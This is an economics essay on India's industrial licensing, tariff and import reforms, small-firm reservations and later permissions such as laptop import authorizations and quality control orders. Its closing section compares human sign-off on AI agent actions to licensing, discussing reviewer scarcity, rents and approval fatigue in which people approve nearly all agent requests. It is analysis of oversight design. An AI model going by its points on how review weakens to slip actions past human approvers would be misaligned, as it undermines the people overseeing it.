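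The timing is another reason to doubt that licensing was the main cause of the misallocation. Hsieh and Klenow's data run to 1994, three years after the government ended most of the remaining licensing, and they found that the allocation of labor and capital may have worsened over the period. Three years may be too short for firms to adjust, especially during a payments crisis, but if licensing had been the main cause, there should have been at least some sign of improvement.

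### Why manufacturing as a whole responded weakly

Delicensing did not lead to an industrial boom like those in South Korea, where manufacturing grew by about 17 percent a year between 1960 and 1980, and China, where it grew by 12 percent a year between 1990 and 2005. Gupta and colleagues found that output in India's registered factories grew only about 1 percentage point a year faster from 1993 to 2004 than it had before. Manufacturing growth was also uneven, at 11 percent a year in 1991–96, 3 percent in 1996–2001 and 10 percent in 2001–06, according to official figures.

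By then, about twenty years had passed since the government freed the first industries from licensing, so Gupta and colleagues did not think delay could explain the weak response. They argued that other obstacles became more important once firms no longer needed licenses. Industries that used a lot of power and transport gained less from delicensing than others. So did labor-intensive industries, which should have done well in a country with so many workers. States with better infrastructure, better-developed banks and fewer regulations of their own gained more.

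Once licenses were abolished, a compressor company in Madras might no longer need Delhi's permission to double its factory, but it would still need electricity, a loan, and several state government approvals. If any one of these was unavailable, removing the license would make little difference, even though licensing could have been a real obstacle too.

It is harder to say which of the other obstacles mattered most. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that states with lighter regulation also tended to have better roads and banks and higher incomes, so the effects are hard to separate. Their measure of state regulation also comes from surveys in the 2000s, well after most of the growth they were trying to explain. Some states may have eased their rules only after their industries did well.

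### Who gained and who lost

New firms gained market share, but older firms kept most of it. In Alfaro and Chari's data, firms founded before the 1991 reform still had 84 percent of sales in the average industry in 2003–05, down from 99 percent in 1989–90. Kandilov, in *Deregulation and Firm Investment*, found that delicensing in the 1990s raised investment by manufacturers, mostly because smaller firms invested more, and that firms in states with better credit conditions benefited more.

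Among established firms, the most productive probably gained. Aghion and colleagues divided the states into thirds by output per worker in each industry. After delicensing, output in the top third was about 60 percent higher relative to the middle third, and output in the bottom third about 40 percent lower. These numbers greatly exaggerate the effect, because the study sorted the states by productivity in the same year in which it measured output. An industry that had an unusually good year for any reason would have high output and be more likely to count as productive. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since a firm with low costs has more to gain from being allowed to grow.

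Some established firms did not face new Indian rivals immediately. Cars were among the products that still needed licenses in 1991, so Hindustan Motors kept its protection from new domestic rivals for the time being.

Weak firms lost sales, but Alfaro and Chari found that few closed, even though many new firms entered. They cite World Bank figures from 2005 that imply a bankruptcy rate of about one Indian firm in 2,500. The rate was nearly four times as high in Thailand and almost ninety times as high in the United States. Bankruptcy procedures were long, and a large firm needed permission to dismiss its workers, which may be one reason so little labor and capital moved to better firms. In the earlier example, total output rises only if the worse compressor maker gives up 50 of its workers. If it keeps them all and sells fewer compressors, its rival has to find workers elsewhere.

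The effects on workers are harder to determine. Aghion and colleagues found no clear average effect of delicensing on factory employment, but they found that labor law strongly affected where the jobs went. They estimated that West Bengal had 18 percent fewer factory jobs in 1997 than it would have had if labor law had not changed the effects of delicensing, while Tamil Nadu had 10 percent more. A worker in Calcutta could not easily take a new job in Madras, over a thousand kilometers away, where most people speak a different language. Across India, factory employment stagnated in the mid-1990s and then fell until the early 2000s.

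These studies also leave out most manufacturing workers. In 2000–01, registered factories produced almost two-thirds of Indian manufacturing's value added but provided only about 20 percent of its jobs. The rest were in small workshops that had never needed an industrial license. Delicensing could still have brought these workshops orders from growing factories or taken away their customers. Besley and Burgess found that pro-worker amendments reduced output in registered factories but increased it in unregistered ones, so some of the work that West Bengal's factories lost may have gone to its workshops, where labor law protected workers less.

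## What happened when import controls and small-firm reservations ended

The end of industrial licensing in July 1991 let a compressor maker build a bigger factory, but the company still needed foreign bearings to run it, and might also want to make pumps, which the government reserved for small firms. The government began to free imports of materials and machinery that month, but restricted imports of most consumer goods for about another decade. It did not begin seriously shortening the list of products reserved for small firms until 1997.

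### Cutting a tariff and abolishing a license

The bearing that costs 100 rupees abroad sells for 200 in Bombay because licenses are scarce. If the government cuts the duty from 50 to 20 percent but licenses no more bearings, the same number arrive and still sell for 200.

| Policy | Price in Bombay | Duty per bearing | License holder's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| License limit, 50% duty | 200 | 50 | 50 |
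| License limit, 20% duty | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| No license, 50% duty | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| No license, 20% duty | 120 | 20 | 0 |

While a limit on imports lasts, a lower duty only moves money from the government to the license holder. A compressor maker that buys its bearings from a trader gains nothing until the limit ends.

India eased import licensing and cut tariffs at about the same time. *Trade Liberalization and Firm Productivity* (Topalova and Khandelwal 2010) reports that the share of products under licenses or similar limits fell from 87 percent in 1987–88 to 45 percent in 1994–95. The average tariff fell from 87 percent in 1990 to 43 percent in 1996.

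Economists have mostly studied the tariffs, because good figures exist for each product and year, while records of the licenses are less detailed. If the industries with the biggest tariff cuts also had the most licensing requirements removed, the estimated effect of tariffs includes some of the effect of ending licenses. These studies also compare industries with each other, so they would not capture any benefit that ending licenses brought to every industry equally.

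### Productivity after the tariff cuts

Topalova and Khandelwal followed about 4,100 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1996. They estimated each company's productivity, meaning its output relative to the output expected from its labor, materials, power and capital. They then compared industries that had large tariff cuts with industries that had small ones.

They separated the tariff on an industry's own product from the tariffs on its inputs, which they weighted by each input's share of the product's value. If bearings make up 20 percent of a compressor's value and carry a 100 percent tariff, and steel makes up 30 percent and carries a 60 percent tariff, the compressor maker's input tariff is 38 percent.

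Cutting the tariff on a company's own product by 10 percentage points raised its productivity by about 0.3 percent, while cutting its input tariff by the same amount raised it by 4.8 percent. This comparison overstates the difference, because bearings and steel make up only half of the compressor's value, so the government would have to cut both of their tariffs by 20 points to lower the input tariff by 10.

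By Topalova and Khandelwal's estimate, the 22-point fall in input tariffs over the period would have raised productivity by 10.6 percent. Average productivity rose by only 8 percent. Something else may have held it back, but the estimate may also be too high. The estimate shrank by more than 40 percent when they used only companies with data for every year, and by about as much when they used a different statistical method to account for each company's past productivity. They also had to measure output by revenue, so a company that raised its profit margin could appear to have become more efficient.

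The estimates would be misleading if officials had cut tariffs most in industries that were about to improve. This seems unlikely for the early cuts, since the industries with the highest tariffs generally got the largest cuts, and an industry's productivity did not predict its next tariff. From 1997 less productive industries tended to keep higher tariffs, so Topalova and Khandelwal ended their main analysis in 1996.

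The best evidence on import licensing itself comes from comparing consumer goods with other products. By 1996 firms could import 93 percent of basic industrial products without a license, but only 34 percent of non-durable consumer goods. Tariffs fell by similar amounts in both groups. For makers of basic goods, materials and machinery, a 10-point cut in the tariff on their own products raised productivity by 0.9 percent, but for makers of consumer goods it had no detectable effect. This is the result to expect from the bearing example, because a lower tariff brings in no extra foreign competition while licenses still limit imports. But the difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, and the groups differ in many other ways.

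Industrial licensing seems to have weakened the effect of the tariff cuts too. In a regression that controls for other reforms, a 10-point cut raised productivity by about 0.6 percent in industries free of licensing but did not raise it in fully licensed ones. A company facing cheaper foreign compressors could not easily respond if it needed permission to change its products or the size of its factory. Licensed industries may have differed in other ways, but the result supports the view that the two systems did more harm together than either did alone.

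State labor law made little difference to the effect of tariffs, although Aghion and colleagues found that it made a large difference to the effect of delicensing. The results may differ because Topalova and Khandelwal assigned each company to the state of its registered office, so a company with its registered office in Bombay and its factory in Madras counted as a Bombay company.

Most of the productivity gain seems to have come from companies improving rather than from better companies taking business from worse ones. Harrison, Martin and Nataraj (2011) found that shifts in market share mattered immediately after 1991, but that average improvement accounted for most of the gain over the whole period from 1985 to 2004. Sivadasan also found that existing plants improved after the reforms.

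### New materials and new products

Indian companies must list their products in their annual reports. Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues (2010) used these lists in *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth* to follow 2,927 manufacturers from 1989 to 1997. The average company increased its number of products by 25 percent over the period.

A 10-percentage-point fall in the tariff on a company's inputs increased the number of products it made by about 3.2 percent. Input tariffs fell by 24 points, which implies a 7.7 percent increase in products, or 31 percent of the total increase. The estimate hardly changed when Goldberg and colleagues controlled for earlier trends in each industry and for the other reforms. A simple comparison of 1989 with 1997 gave almost the same figure, but its margin of error included zero.

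Real imports of materials, parts and machinery rose by 227 percent between 1987 and 2000, compared with 90 percent for finished goods. About two-thirds of the growth in materials, parts and machinery came from kinds of goods that India had not imported at all in 1987. A firm that can't get a part may be unable to make a product at all, rather than just earning less on it because the part is expensive.

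Goldberg and colleagues tried to separate the benefits of new inputs from those of cheaper ones. They estimated that new inputs alone led the average company to add 3.4 percent more products, nearly half the total effect of lower input tariffs. But this estimate was not statistically significant when they included both benefits in the same regression. The evidence that lower input tariffs led to new products is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they did so.

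Import licensing had probably kept some of these goods out. But a high tariff can also stop imports of a good that few people want, because sales may not cover the cost of finding a supplier and arranging shipping. The study measures tariffs, so it cannot show how many of the new goods had been missing because of licensing.

Goldberg and colleagues also checked whether delicensing led companies to add products. It did not seem to, which is surprising because the 1951 Act had required a license for any "new article". By 1989, getting the right materials may have been a bigger obstacle for these mostly large companies than getting an industrial license.

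### The price of machinery

Johri and Rahman studied import licenses more directly in *The Rise and Fall of India's Relative Investment Price* (2022). They compared the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, with the price of consumer goods. Relative to a world benchmark, this ratio rose 44 percent in India from 1981 to 1991, then fell 26 percent by 2006.

One explanation is that the government limited imports of foreign machines while the economy grew, so firms bid up the price of the few that arrived. A model of the economy with such a limit produced a 23 percent rise in the price before the reforms and a 31 percent fall afterward. In the model, ending the limit and cutting tariffs by 71 percentage points eventually raised output per worker by 20 percent, after allowing for ordinary productivity growth.

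In a draft of the paper, Johri and Rahman (2017), the gain is slightly smaller, at 17.8 percent. Tariff cuts account for 6.5 percentage points and the end of the import limit for the other 11.3. The economy takes more than 60 years to reach the full gain, though most of it comes in the first 15.

The division is doubtful because nobody observed the import limit. Johri and Rahman inferred it from the fall in imports of machinery and materials relative to consumption, concluding that it must have tightened by 3.5 percent a year. Anything else that reduced those imports would therefore be mistaken for tighter licensing. The rupee lost value and import duties rose during the 1980s, but the draft holds the foreign price of machines and the tariff constant until 1991.

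The draft also implies an implausibly large license premium. In the model, a machine that cost 100 rupees abroad cost 371 in India by 1991. Duty accounts for 72 rupees of the difference, leaving a premium of 199 percent on the import license. That is about ten times the 20 percent one firm offered for transferable licenses in 1990, and by then the government had made many machines easier to import. Licensing probably made machinery more expensive, but it likely accounts for less of the gain than the draft suggests.

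### The products reserved for small firms

The list of products reserved for small firms grew from 47 items in 1967 to more than 1,000 by 1996, according to *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017). The government hoped that small workshops would employ many of the people who could not find other work. The only official test for adding a product was whether small firms could make it, and a government committee later called the choices arbitrary.

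In 2000 a firm counted as small if its plant and machinery had originally cost no more than 10 million rupees, or a little over $200,000. Larger firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but only at their existing level of output. To expand or to start making a reserved product, a large firm had to promise to export most of what it made.

If a small pump maker with machinery worth 9 million rupees bought another machine for 2 million, it would exceed the size limit. It would have to do without the machine or stop making pumps for the Indian market. Officials had much less discretion over reservation than over industrial licenses, since the size limit was the same for every firm. Reservation could therefore hold back a good firm even if every official was honest and prompt.

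Import reform made it harder to defend reserving products for small firms. Once India allowed imports of a reserved product, a large foreign company could sell it in India, but a new large Indian company could not make it for the Indian market. Officials also worried that the large firms already making reserved products would face only small domestic rivals. A committee began reviewing the list in 1995, and the government removed 15 products in 1997, 51 in 2002, roughly 100 to 250 a year from 2003 to 2008, and the last ones in 2015.

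### Who grew after de-reservation

Because the government removed the reservations gradually, Martin and colleagues could compare factories whose products it freed early with those whose products it freed later or had never reserved. They followed registered factories from 2000 to 2007, with around 30,000 or more in the data each year. In 2000, 26 percent of these factories made at least one reserved product.

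For the average affected factory, output rose by about 2 percent and wages by about 1 percent, with no clear change in employment. These averages combine very different results for factories that already made the product and those that started making it after the government stopped reserving it for small firms.

| Change after de-reservation | Existing producers | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −2% | +8% |
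| Output | −2% | +26% |
| Capital | −1% | +9% |
| Average wage | No change | +7% |
| Output per worker | −2% | +20% |

All the figures for entrants are statistically significant, but for existing producers only the fall in employment is. The entrants' gains may be partly due to which factories chose to enter, since a factory already doing well is more likely to take on a new product. Martin and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not eliminate it, by allowing each group of factories that switched products in the same year its own growth path in their estimates.

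Existing producers that the size limit had been holding back grew, while smaller ones shrank. *Removing Small-Scale Reservations And Quality Upgradation* (Pahurkar, 2025) found that existing producers also improved the quality of their products, and that large and productive firms accounted for most of the improvement. So the pump maker with 9 million rupees of machinery probably gained, while a workshop with 1 million may have lost customers to it.

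Martin and colleagues estimated the effect on total employment by comparing districts where many factory workers made the freed products with districts where few did. In the average district, the freed products accounted for 7.6 percent of factory employment, and freeing them was associated with a 6 percent rise in total factory jobs.

This large gain may overstate the national effect. If a company opened a pump factory in an exposed district instead of elsewhere, the comparison would count jobs that had only changed location. But employment in small unregistered workshops showed no clear change, so the new factory jobs do not seem to have come at their expense. It is also unlikely, then, that de-reservation simply pushed workers out of registered factories into worse jobs.

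Martin and colleagues point out that their 6 percent gain in jobs is close to the nearly 7 percent gain an earlier economic model predicted from ending reservation. The match is weak support, however, because the model's figure was for output per worker.

### Did growth accelerate before the reforms?

None of these studies can measure the combined effect of the reforms on the whole economy. The synthetic control method can estimate it by comparing India with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match India's path before 1991. Suppose an equal mix of two countries tracked Indian income closely until then. If income in the mix grew by 40 percent by 2000 and Indian income grew by 75 percent, Indian income would end up 25 percent higher than the mix's.

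Irwin cites an analysis of this kind by Amaya (2020), which estimated that the reforms had raised national income by 25 percent by 2000, or about 2.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Growth in output per worker rose from 2.4 to 4.6 percent a year in the reform period, according to figures from Bosworth and Collins quoted in a draft by Johri and Rahman. If Amaya's estimate is right, the reforms account for roughly the whole increase.

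The economists Dani Rodrik and Arvind Subramanian argued in 2004 that growth had accelerated around 1980, a decade before the main reforms. They thought the cause was a friendlier government attitude toward business after Indira Gandhi returned to power that year. In their view, the government began to help existing companies make money without exposing them to much new competition.

Critics have replied that the 1970s were an unusually bad baseline. India fought a war with Pakistan in 1971, oil prices soared in 1973, and Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties from 1975 to 1977. Output per worker barely grew that decade. Panagariya and others have also argued that the best years of the 1980s came at the end of the decade, after Rajiv Gandhi's partial reforms, and that the government sustained growth by borrowing until the crisis of 1991. These are good reasons to doubt that the growth of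 the 1980s could have continued unchanged. But a recovery from bad years would normally fade within a few years, and faster growth lasted throughout the 1980s, so the critics have not fully answered Rodrik and Subramanian.

Amaya's estimate has problems too. It is too low if India could not have kept borrowing as it did in the 1980s, because growth without the reforms would then have been slower than the comparison assumes. It is too high if the comparison relies on countries that suffered in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The method also cannot separate the effect of ending licensing from the effects of the devaluation, the tariff cuts and the opening to foreign investment, which began at about the same time.

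Growth may well have accelerated twice, first around 1980 and again in the early 1990s. Irwin also cites work by Lant Pritchett and colleagues (2016), who date an acceleration from 1993 and estimate that it added $1,200 per person to Indian incomes over nine years.

The earlier acceleration suggests that licensing did not make faster growth impossible. In 1980 most large factories still needed industrial licenses, most imports faced controls, and the list of products reserved for small firms was getting longer. But the economy might have grown faster still without these restrictions. If Rodrik and Subramanian are right about the government's attitude, officials may also have made licensing less harmful by approving more applications under much the same laws.

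The later acceleration is weak evidence about the effects of industrial licensing in particular, because much of it came from services, most of which had never needed an industrial license. Service companies did benefit from easier imports of computers and other equipment. In Johri and Rahman's draft, freer imports of machinery explain about a fifth of the rise in growth of output per worker between 1991 and 2006, but that figure combines the effects of tariffs and licenses and depends on the same doubtful import limit.

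## Permissions that survived or returned after 1991

The reforms of July 1991 ended most industrial licensing but kept some licenses, mainly for dangerous or military goods. Since then the government has created new permissions that critics compare to the old import licenses. Many Indians believe that the money firms once spent on licenses now goes into getting land, mines and public contracts.

### The industries still licensed

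The government at first kept licensing for 18 groups of products. *Objectives of new industrial policy* (2022), a set of teaching notes from the Indian university CSJMU, gives the reasons as security and strategic concerns, hazardous products and environmental damage. These reasons don't explain the whole early list, which included sugar, cars and refrigerators. Making refrigerators, for example, doesn't seem especially hazardous. The Delhi government's *List of Industries in Respect of which industrial Licensing is compulsory*, which seems to date from those years, also includes newsprint and writing paper, though the environmental reason could cover these because paper mills can pollute rivers.

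Later governments cut the list of licensed industries to five groups. In 2016 Parliament removed drinking alcohol from the 1951 Act because the states already regulated it. That left defense equipment, industrial explosives, certain hazardous chemicals and tobacco products such as cigarettes. India Briefing's *Industrial Licensing in India* attributes the remaining licenses to environmental, safety and strategic concerns.

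The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, part of the commerce ministry, grants most of these licenses. According to Make in India Defence, a government website, makers of tanks, warships, military aircraft and ammunition are licensed under the arms laws, while some other defense goods still come under the 1951 Act. Products not on the defense list need no license.

A safety license, unlike a license that allocates planned capacity, can go to every firm that meets the standard. If five firms with safe plants apply to make detonators, officials can approve all five. In 1965, once officials had licensed enough compressor production to fill the plan target, they refused the next applicant however good its factory was. Capacity licenses were deliberately scarce, which made them valuable. Safety licenses become scarce only if few firms can meet the standard, or if officials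 are slow or unfair in applying it. Safety is also easier to judge, since an inspector can check the distance between an explosives store and the nearest house, but nobody can reliably forecast how many compressors India will need in five years.

A safety license can still be worth money to its holder. The government tender disputed in the Delhi High Court case *W.P.(C) 4748/2025* (2025) required bidders to hold a valid industrial license. A firm whose license arrives after bidding closes loses the contract, so even a delay unrelated to safety helps its rivals.

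### Whether the rents moved to land and mines

The government still decides who may mine coal, build on farmland or run a port. Many critics of the reforms argue that corruption moved to these decisions after 1991.

In a 2012 paper, the economists Aditi Gandhi and Michael Walton found that about 60 percent of Indian billionaires' wealth belonged to people whose main businesses were in fields that depend heavily on the government, such as real estate, construction, mining and cement. The figure shows where rents were likely but not how much of the wealth came from them, since a builder can also get rich by building well. The political scientists Devesh Kapur and Milan Vaishnav found that cement use fell around state elections. They reasoned that builders were giving cash to politicians' campaigns and had less left for construction. This is better evidence of hidden payments, though it does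 not show what the builders got in return.

Coal is the clearest example. From 1993 a committee of officials chose, without an auction, which private companies could have coal deposits for their own use. The committee had much the same freedom as the old Licensing Committee, and the deposits it gave away were valuable. In 2014 the Supreme Court found the allocations arbitrary and illegal and canceled 214 of the 218 it had examined.

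But the government cannot eliminate the rent from coal by abolishing the permission to mine it, as it can with compressors, where new factories open, the price falls and customers get the benefit. Good coal deposits are limited, so if coal costs 600 rupees a ton to dig and sells for 1,000, there is a rent of 400 rupees whoever mines it. If the government gives the deposit away, the miner keeps the 400 rupees or shares it with whoever made the decision. If it holds an auction, competition between bidders should send most of the rent to the treasury, which is roughly what the government tried to achieve with its coal auctions after 2014.

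Competition removed at least some of the rents from industrial licenses. The rents on coal had always existed and grew as India used more electricity, so they were not license rents that had moved. Land and public contracts were also a source of corrupt money before 1991, as Acharya and colleagues heard in the 1980s.

The critics have a stronger case on land than on coal. A field on the edge of a city may be worth 1 million rupees as farmland and 10 million with permission to build. Some of the difference reflects a good location, which is naturally scarce. But some of it exists only because officials allow building on so few fields, and that part is a rent from barring entry, like the rent on an industrial license.

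Politicians who lost one source of cash may also have pressed harder on the others, since they still had elections to pay for. Testing this would require reliable estimates of total corrupt payments before and after 1991, which nobody has. If land rents tripled while license rents vanished, total corruption could have risen even though delicensing on its own reduced it.

### Import authorizations for laptops

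On 3 August 2023 the Directorate General of Foreign Trade, the successor to the office that issued import licenses before 1991, reintroduced import licensing for computers. Its *Notification No. 23/2023* (2023) required a license, with immediate effect, to import laptops, tablets, servers and some desktops. A customer could still order a single laptop from abroad by courier without a license. A company could also import up to 20 machines at a time for research or testing, as long as it did not sell them and later destroyed or re-exported them.

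The requirement took effect immediately, but one day later, on 4 August, DGFT's *Notification No. 26/2023* (2023) postponed it to 1 November. Before that date, the government replaced the plan with a milder system in which importers apply online and state the quantity and value they want. According to Money9's *Online system launched for IT hardware import*, DGFT promised not to restrict quantity, value or country of origin.

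The official purpose was to ensure that computers came from "trusted" sources, The Northlines reported. This was a reasonable concern, because a compromised server could expose a bank or a ministry. But officials also seem to have wanted to protect Indian manufacturers. Three officials told Kalra, Lawder and Acharya, in the Reuters investigation *India 'screwed up'*, that the government had backed down because India did not yet make many laptops and tablets. That would be an odd reason to drop a rule that was only about security, because a country that makes few computers depends more on foreign ones being safe.

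American officials believed their lobbying had worked. A briefing paper that Kalra and colleagues cite shows that the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, planned to ask India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, to rescind the requirement when they met that August. A US diplomat wrote to colleagues that India's IT ministry had admitted its mistake. Indian officials denied giving in to pressure. Either way, the lobbying differed from most of what firms did in Delhi in the 1960s, when a company that won an import license usually got it for itself. India's 2023 retreat helped every importer, including small ones that had no government lobbying for them.

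The new system does not seem to have limited imports much. An official quoted by India Seatrade News said that India imported $8.4 billion of these goods in 2023–24, against authorizations of about $9.5 billion. If importers as a group were allowed to buy more than they wanted, the permissions were worth little and created little rent. The comparison is rough because the system began halfway through the financial year. Importers may also have asked for more than they needed in case the government became stricter, much as factories exaggerated their capacity before 1991. The totals also don't show whether officials delayed or refused particular firms.

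The larger burden is probably uncertainty. DGFT's *Policy Circular No. 08/2025-26*, issued on 17 December 2025, set the procedure for 2026 only two weeks before the year began. Every authorization under it expires on 31 December 2026, and DGFT may change or suspend the procedure at any time. A company that wants to install servers in spring 2027 therefore has to order them under rules that may change before they arrive.

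In the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), issued in February, India agreed to eliminate "restrictive import licensing procedures" that delay or limit sales of American computing and communications goods. The statement was only a framework for an agreement. By late November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026), changes in American tariffs had sent the two sides back to negotiating, and India was still pursuing a deal.

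### Quality control orders

Quality control orders affect far more products than the laptop rule. When a ministry issues one, nobody may sell or import the product in India unless it meets an Indian standard and carries the mark of the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the national standards body. The official aims are to protect consumers and raise the quality of Indian manufacturing.

India had few quality control orders until recently. *Decoding India's Quality Control Orders*, a 2025 working paper from the Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP), a Delhi think tank, reports an increase from 88 in 2019 to 765 in 2024. These figures apparently count products rather than orders, since a single order can cover several products. The orders also spread from finished goods to the materials that factories use. About 46 percent of the orders in force in December 2024 covered such materials,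 according to Prabhakar and Gupta's *Quality control orders in India's chemical sector* (2026).

An order sets no limit on the quantity of imports, and any foreign factory that meets the standard can in principle get the mark. In that respect it is more like a detonator license than an import license from 1965. In practice, certification can keep out good products because each supplier must spend money and time to get it. Suppose a foreign company sells bearings worth 1 million rupees a year in India and makes a profit of 100,000. If tests, fees and an inspector's visit cost 300,000 rupees, certification would use up three years of profit, so the company may well stop selling to India even though its bearings are excellent. A supplier that sells 50 times as much would hardly notice the same cost. Indian buyers then have fewer suppliers, and those with the mark can charge more.

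The evidence broadly fits this account. The Business Standard editorial *Unconditional reforms* (2026) puts certification at up to six months. CSEP estimates that orders cut imports of affected inputs by 16 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the long term, ThePrint reports. The Global Trade Research Initiative (GTRI), another Delhi think tank, found that the orders caused delays at ports and pushed raw material prices 15 to 20 percent above world levels, according to The Tribune's *Withdrawal of QCOs eases costs for MSMEs*.

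A rule that kept out shoddy goods would also reduce imports, so a fall in imports does not by itself prove that the orders did harm. But if the orders had made Indian products better, exports of those products should have improved. According to a summary of a newspaper article in Vision IAS's *Rethinking quality control* (2026), exports did not improve. Exports depend on many other things, so this is only moderate evidence against the official case.

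In a survey by Japan's trade promotion agency for fiscal 2025, 71.9 percent of Japanese manufacturers in India said certification had affected or would affect their operations, according to Business Standard's *GTRI calls for review of quality control orders to ease trade barriers* (2026). That figure includes firms that only expected trouble, and it does not measure how serious the trouble was.

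Suman Bery, then vice chairman of the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, called the orders worse than tariffs because they were arbitrary, and said the compliance costs were "murder" for small firms. According to Outlook Business, BIS said it had listed about 150 products in advance to raise awareness, with different enforcement dates. Advance notice helps firms prepare but does not make certification cheaper. Bery was criticizing the cost and the choice of products, and his remarks are not evidence that firms paid bribes for certificates.

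There is a good case for quality control orders where a defective product can hurt someone or where buyers cannot judge quality. Business Today's *The rise and rise of Quality Control Orders* (2025) notes that compulsory hallmarking improved the quality of gold products. Jewelry buyers cannot easily tell how pure a ring is, but a textile mill that buys polyester fiber by the ton can test it and change suppliers if it is bad. Krishna and Sharma (2025), in *On quality control orders, a welcome regulatory reset*, accordingly call mandatory certification a blunt instrument for low-risk inputs that are widely traded internationally.

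### Withdrawing the orders

In February 2025 the government announced a high-level committee to review certifications, licenses and permissions outside the financial sector. The committee, headed by Rajiv Gauba, a NITI Aayog member and former cabinet secretary, recommended limiting quality control orders to consumer goods and products where safety is critical. On its advice the government withdrew the orders on 14 items, including plastics, polymers and synthetic fibers, from 12 November 2025 (Nandi 2025, *QCOs for plastics, polymer, synthetic fibres scrapped*). Ministries withdrew or amended orders on up to 76 products within about a week, according to Kant and Mittal (2025) in *Roll back quality control orders on inputs to spur manufacturing*.

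Indian producers of polymers, fibers and metals objected. According to the Tribune, they had relied on the orders to offset their higher costs, and now faced cheap Chinese imports. Their objection suggests that the orders had been serving a purpose other than quality, namely protection. The producers may have a case for it, especially if the Chinese prices are unfairly low, but an import duty would protect them more openly and raise revenue for the government.

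In June 2026 the government tried another approach to the orders still in force, with a Transition Facilitation (Quality Control) Order that lets Indian manufacturers buy from suppliers holding a simpler BIS license (IANS, *DPIIT notifies quality control order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance*, 2026). The simpler scheme relies mainly on laboratory tests and the supplier's own declaration, while the usual one involves inspecting the factory. The government said it wanted to keep supplies flowing while maintaining quality. India Briefing's *Simplified BIS Certification in India* (2026) describes the scheme as a faster route for eligible manufacturers, but Sangeetha G's *Govt Introduces Alternative Import Compliance System Instead of QCOs* (2026) reports that industry also saw a risk of fresh scrutiny.

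The newspaper article that Vision IAS summarizes likened such selective exemptions to the "licence raj". The comparison is exaggerated, since nobody is rationing a fixed quantity of imports, but exempting some firms from an order does differ from withdrawing it. When a ministry withdraws the order on polyester fiber, every mill can buy from anyone without official approval. A selective exemption keeps the order in place and offers some firms an easier route, so somebody has to decide which firms qualify, and firms have a reason to spend money on influencing that decision.

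The same problem could arise with a promise Goyal made in Tokyo in August 2026. After Japanese companies complained about certification, he said India would develop a framework to ease or waive the requirement for high-technology industries. GTRI welcomed the idea but asked for a broader review, because small manufacturers bear the same costs. A workshop that needs one grade of imported steel probably lacks the access to ministers that a chip maker planning a large investment has.

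The Gauba committee can recommend changes, but the ministries that issued the orders have to carry them out. According to Vision IAS, a high-level committee had recommended deferring more than 200 quality control orders, and the government had suspended about 76 by November 2025.

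## What the record suggests about human approval of AI actions

Many firms now use AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, such as ordering supplies, running programs or filling in forms on websites. One way to stop agents from doing harm is human sign-off, which requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Useful actions then have to wait for approval, as they did under the license raj. None of the Indian evidence concerns AI, so the parallels below are inferences from a different setting.

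### The argument from licenses to sign-off

The argument that sign-off would go the way of Indian licensing has four premises:

1. If an action requires approval and there is no other way to take it, whoever gives the approval can withhold something valuable.
2. If approvals are scarce, they carry a rent.
3. Rents attract bribes, lobbying and pre-emption.
4. Sign-off on AI actions would leave firms no other route, and approvals would be scarce.

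If all four are true, firms will spend resources competing for approvals, as they did in Delhi.

An approval is worth only as much as the applicant would lose without it. In 1965, a firm that could not get an import license had to buy on the black market or do without the goods. When an AI agent cannot get an order approved, the firm can often ask an employee to place it. If that takes ten minutes and the employee costs $30 an hour, the approval is worth about $5. It is worth much more to a firm that no longer has the staff to do its agents' work.

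The premise about scarcity matters most, because India's rents came from import quotas and limits on industrial capacity rather than from the need for official approval itself. A license for a product on the free list, for example, had little scarcity value.

Requiring human approval doesn't set a quota on AI actions, but reviewers can run out of time. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 purchases a day, and five reviewers spend two minutes on each over an eight-hour day. They can review 1,200, and the other 8,800 either wait or go through unreviewed. Reviewing all 10,000 would leave about 14 seconds for each.

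If the unread orders have to wait, a review becomes valuable. Suppose profits on the orders are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the 1,200 most profitable orders are reviewed each day, the least profitable of them is worth $88, so a place in the queue would sell for roughly that much. The 1,200 places would carry a total rent of about $105,000 a day, even though nobody set a limit on purchases.

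However, the company can hire more reviewers. If each costs $480 a day and handles 240 orders, a review costs $2. The company would gain by hiring until it had about 41 reviewers, enough to cover every order worth more than $2, and the rent would almost disappear. The Indian government could not end its scarcity this way, because more clerks would not have produced more foreign exchange. Reviews should stay scarce only where something prevents hiring, such as a fixed budget, a shortage of qualified people or a law that lets only one office approve.

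An approver can also create scarcity without a quota by holding back, like the subordinate in the Santhanam Committee's account who withheld signed orders.

People compete for rents only if they can improve their chances of getting them, as they can in Krueger's model. Within a company, a supplier might bribe a reviewer to approve its sales, though suppliers could already bribe the employees who did the buying. Departments might also compete for reviewers' time. An AI agent can file an extra request at almost no cost, so a department could file 1,000 requests when it wanted only 100 orders, much as Indian business houses submitted several applications for one opening. If other departments did the same, they would waste a great deal of the reviewers' time. The company could discourage this by charging each department for its reviews.

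The last premise, that sign-off would share these features, is the weakest when a company reviews its own agents. The company employs the reviewer, can audit or replace them, and loses money if they are slow, whereas a licensing official in Delhi lost nothing when a compressor factory opened 18 months late. The reviewer's job is also to prevent harm, not to ration output, so they can approve every safe request, as with the safety licenses that survived 1991. But a safety purpose does not guarantee this, since Indian producers came to rely on quality control orders for protection from imports. The argument is therefore stronger where a government office, or a private body with a legal monopoly, gives the approval.

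### How well people review requests

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the American company Anthropic, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them for whole tasks.

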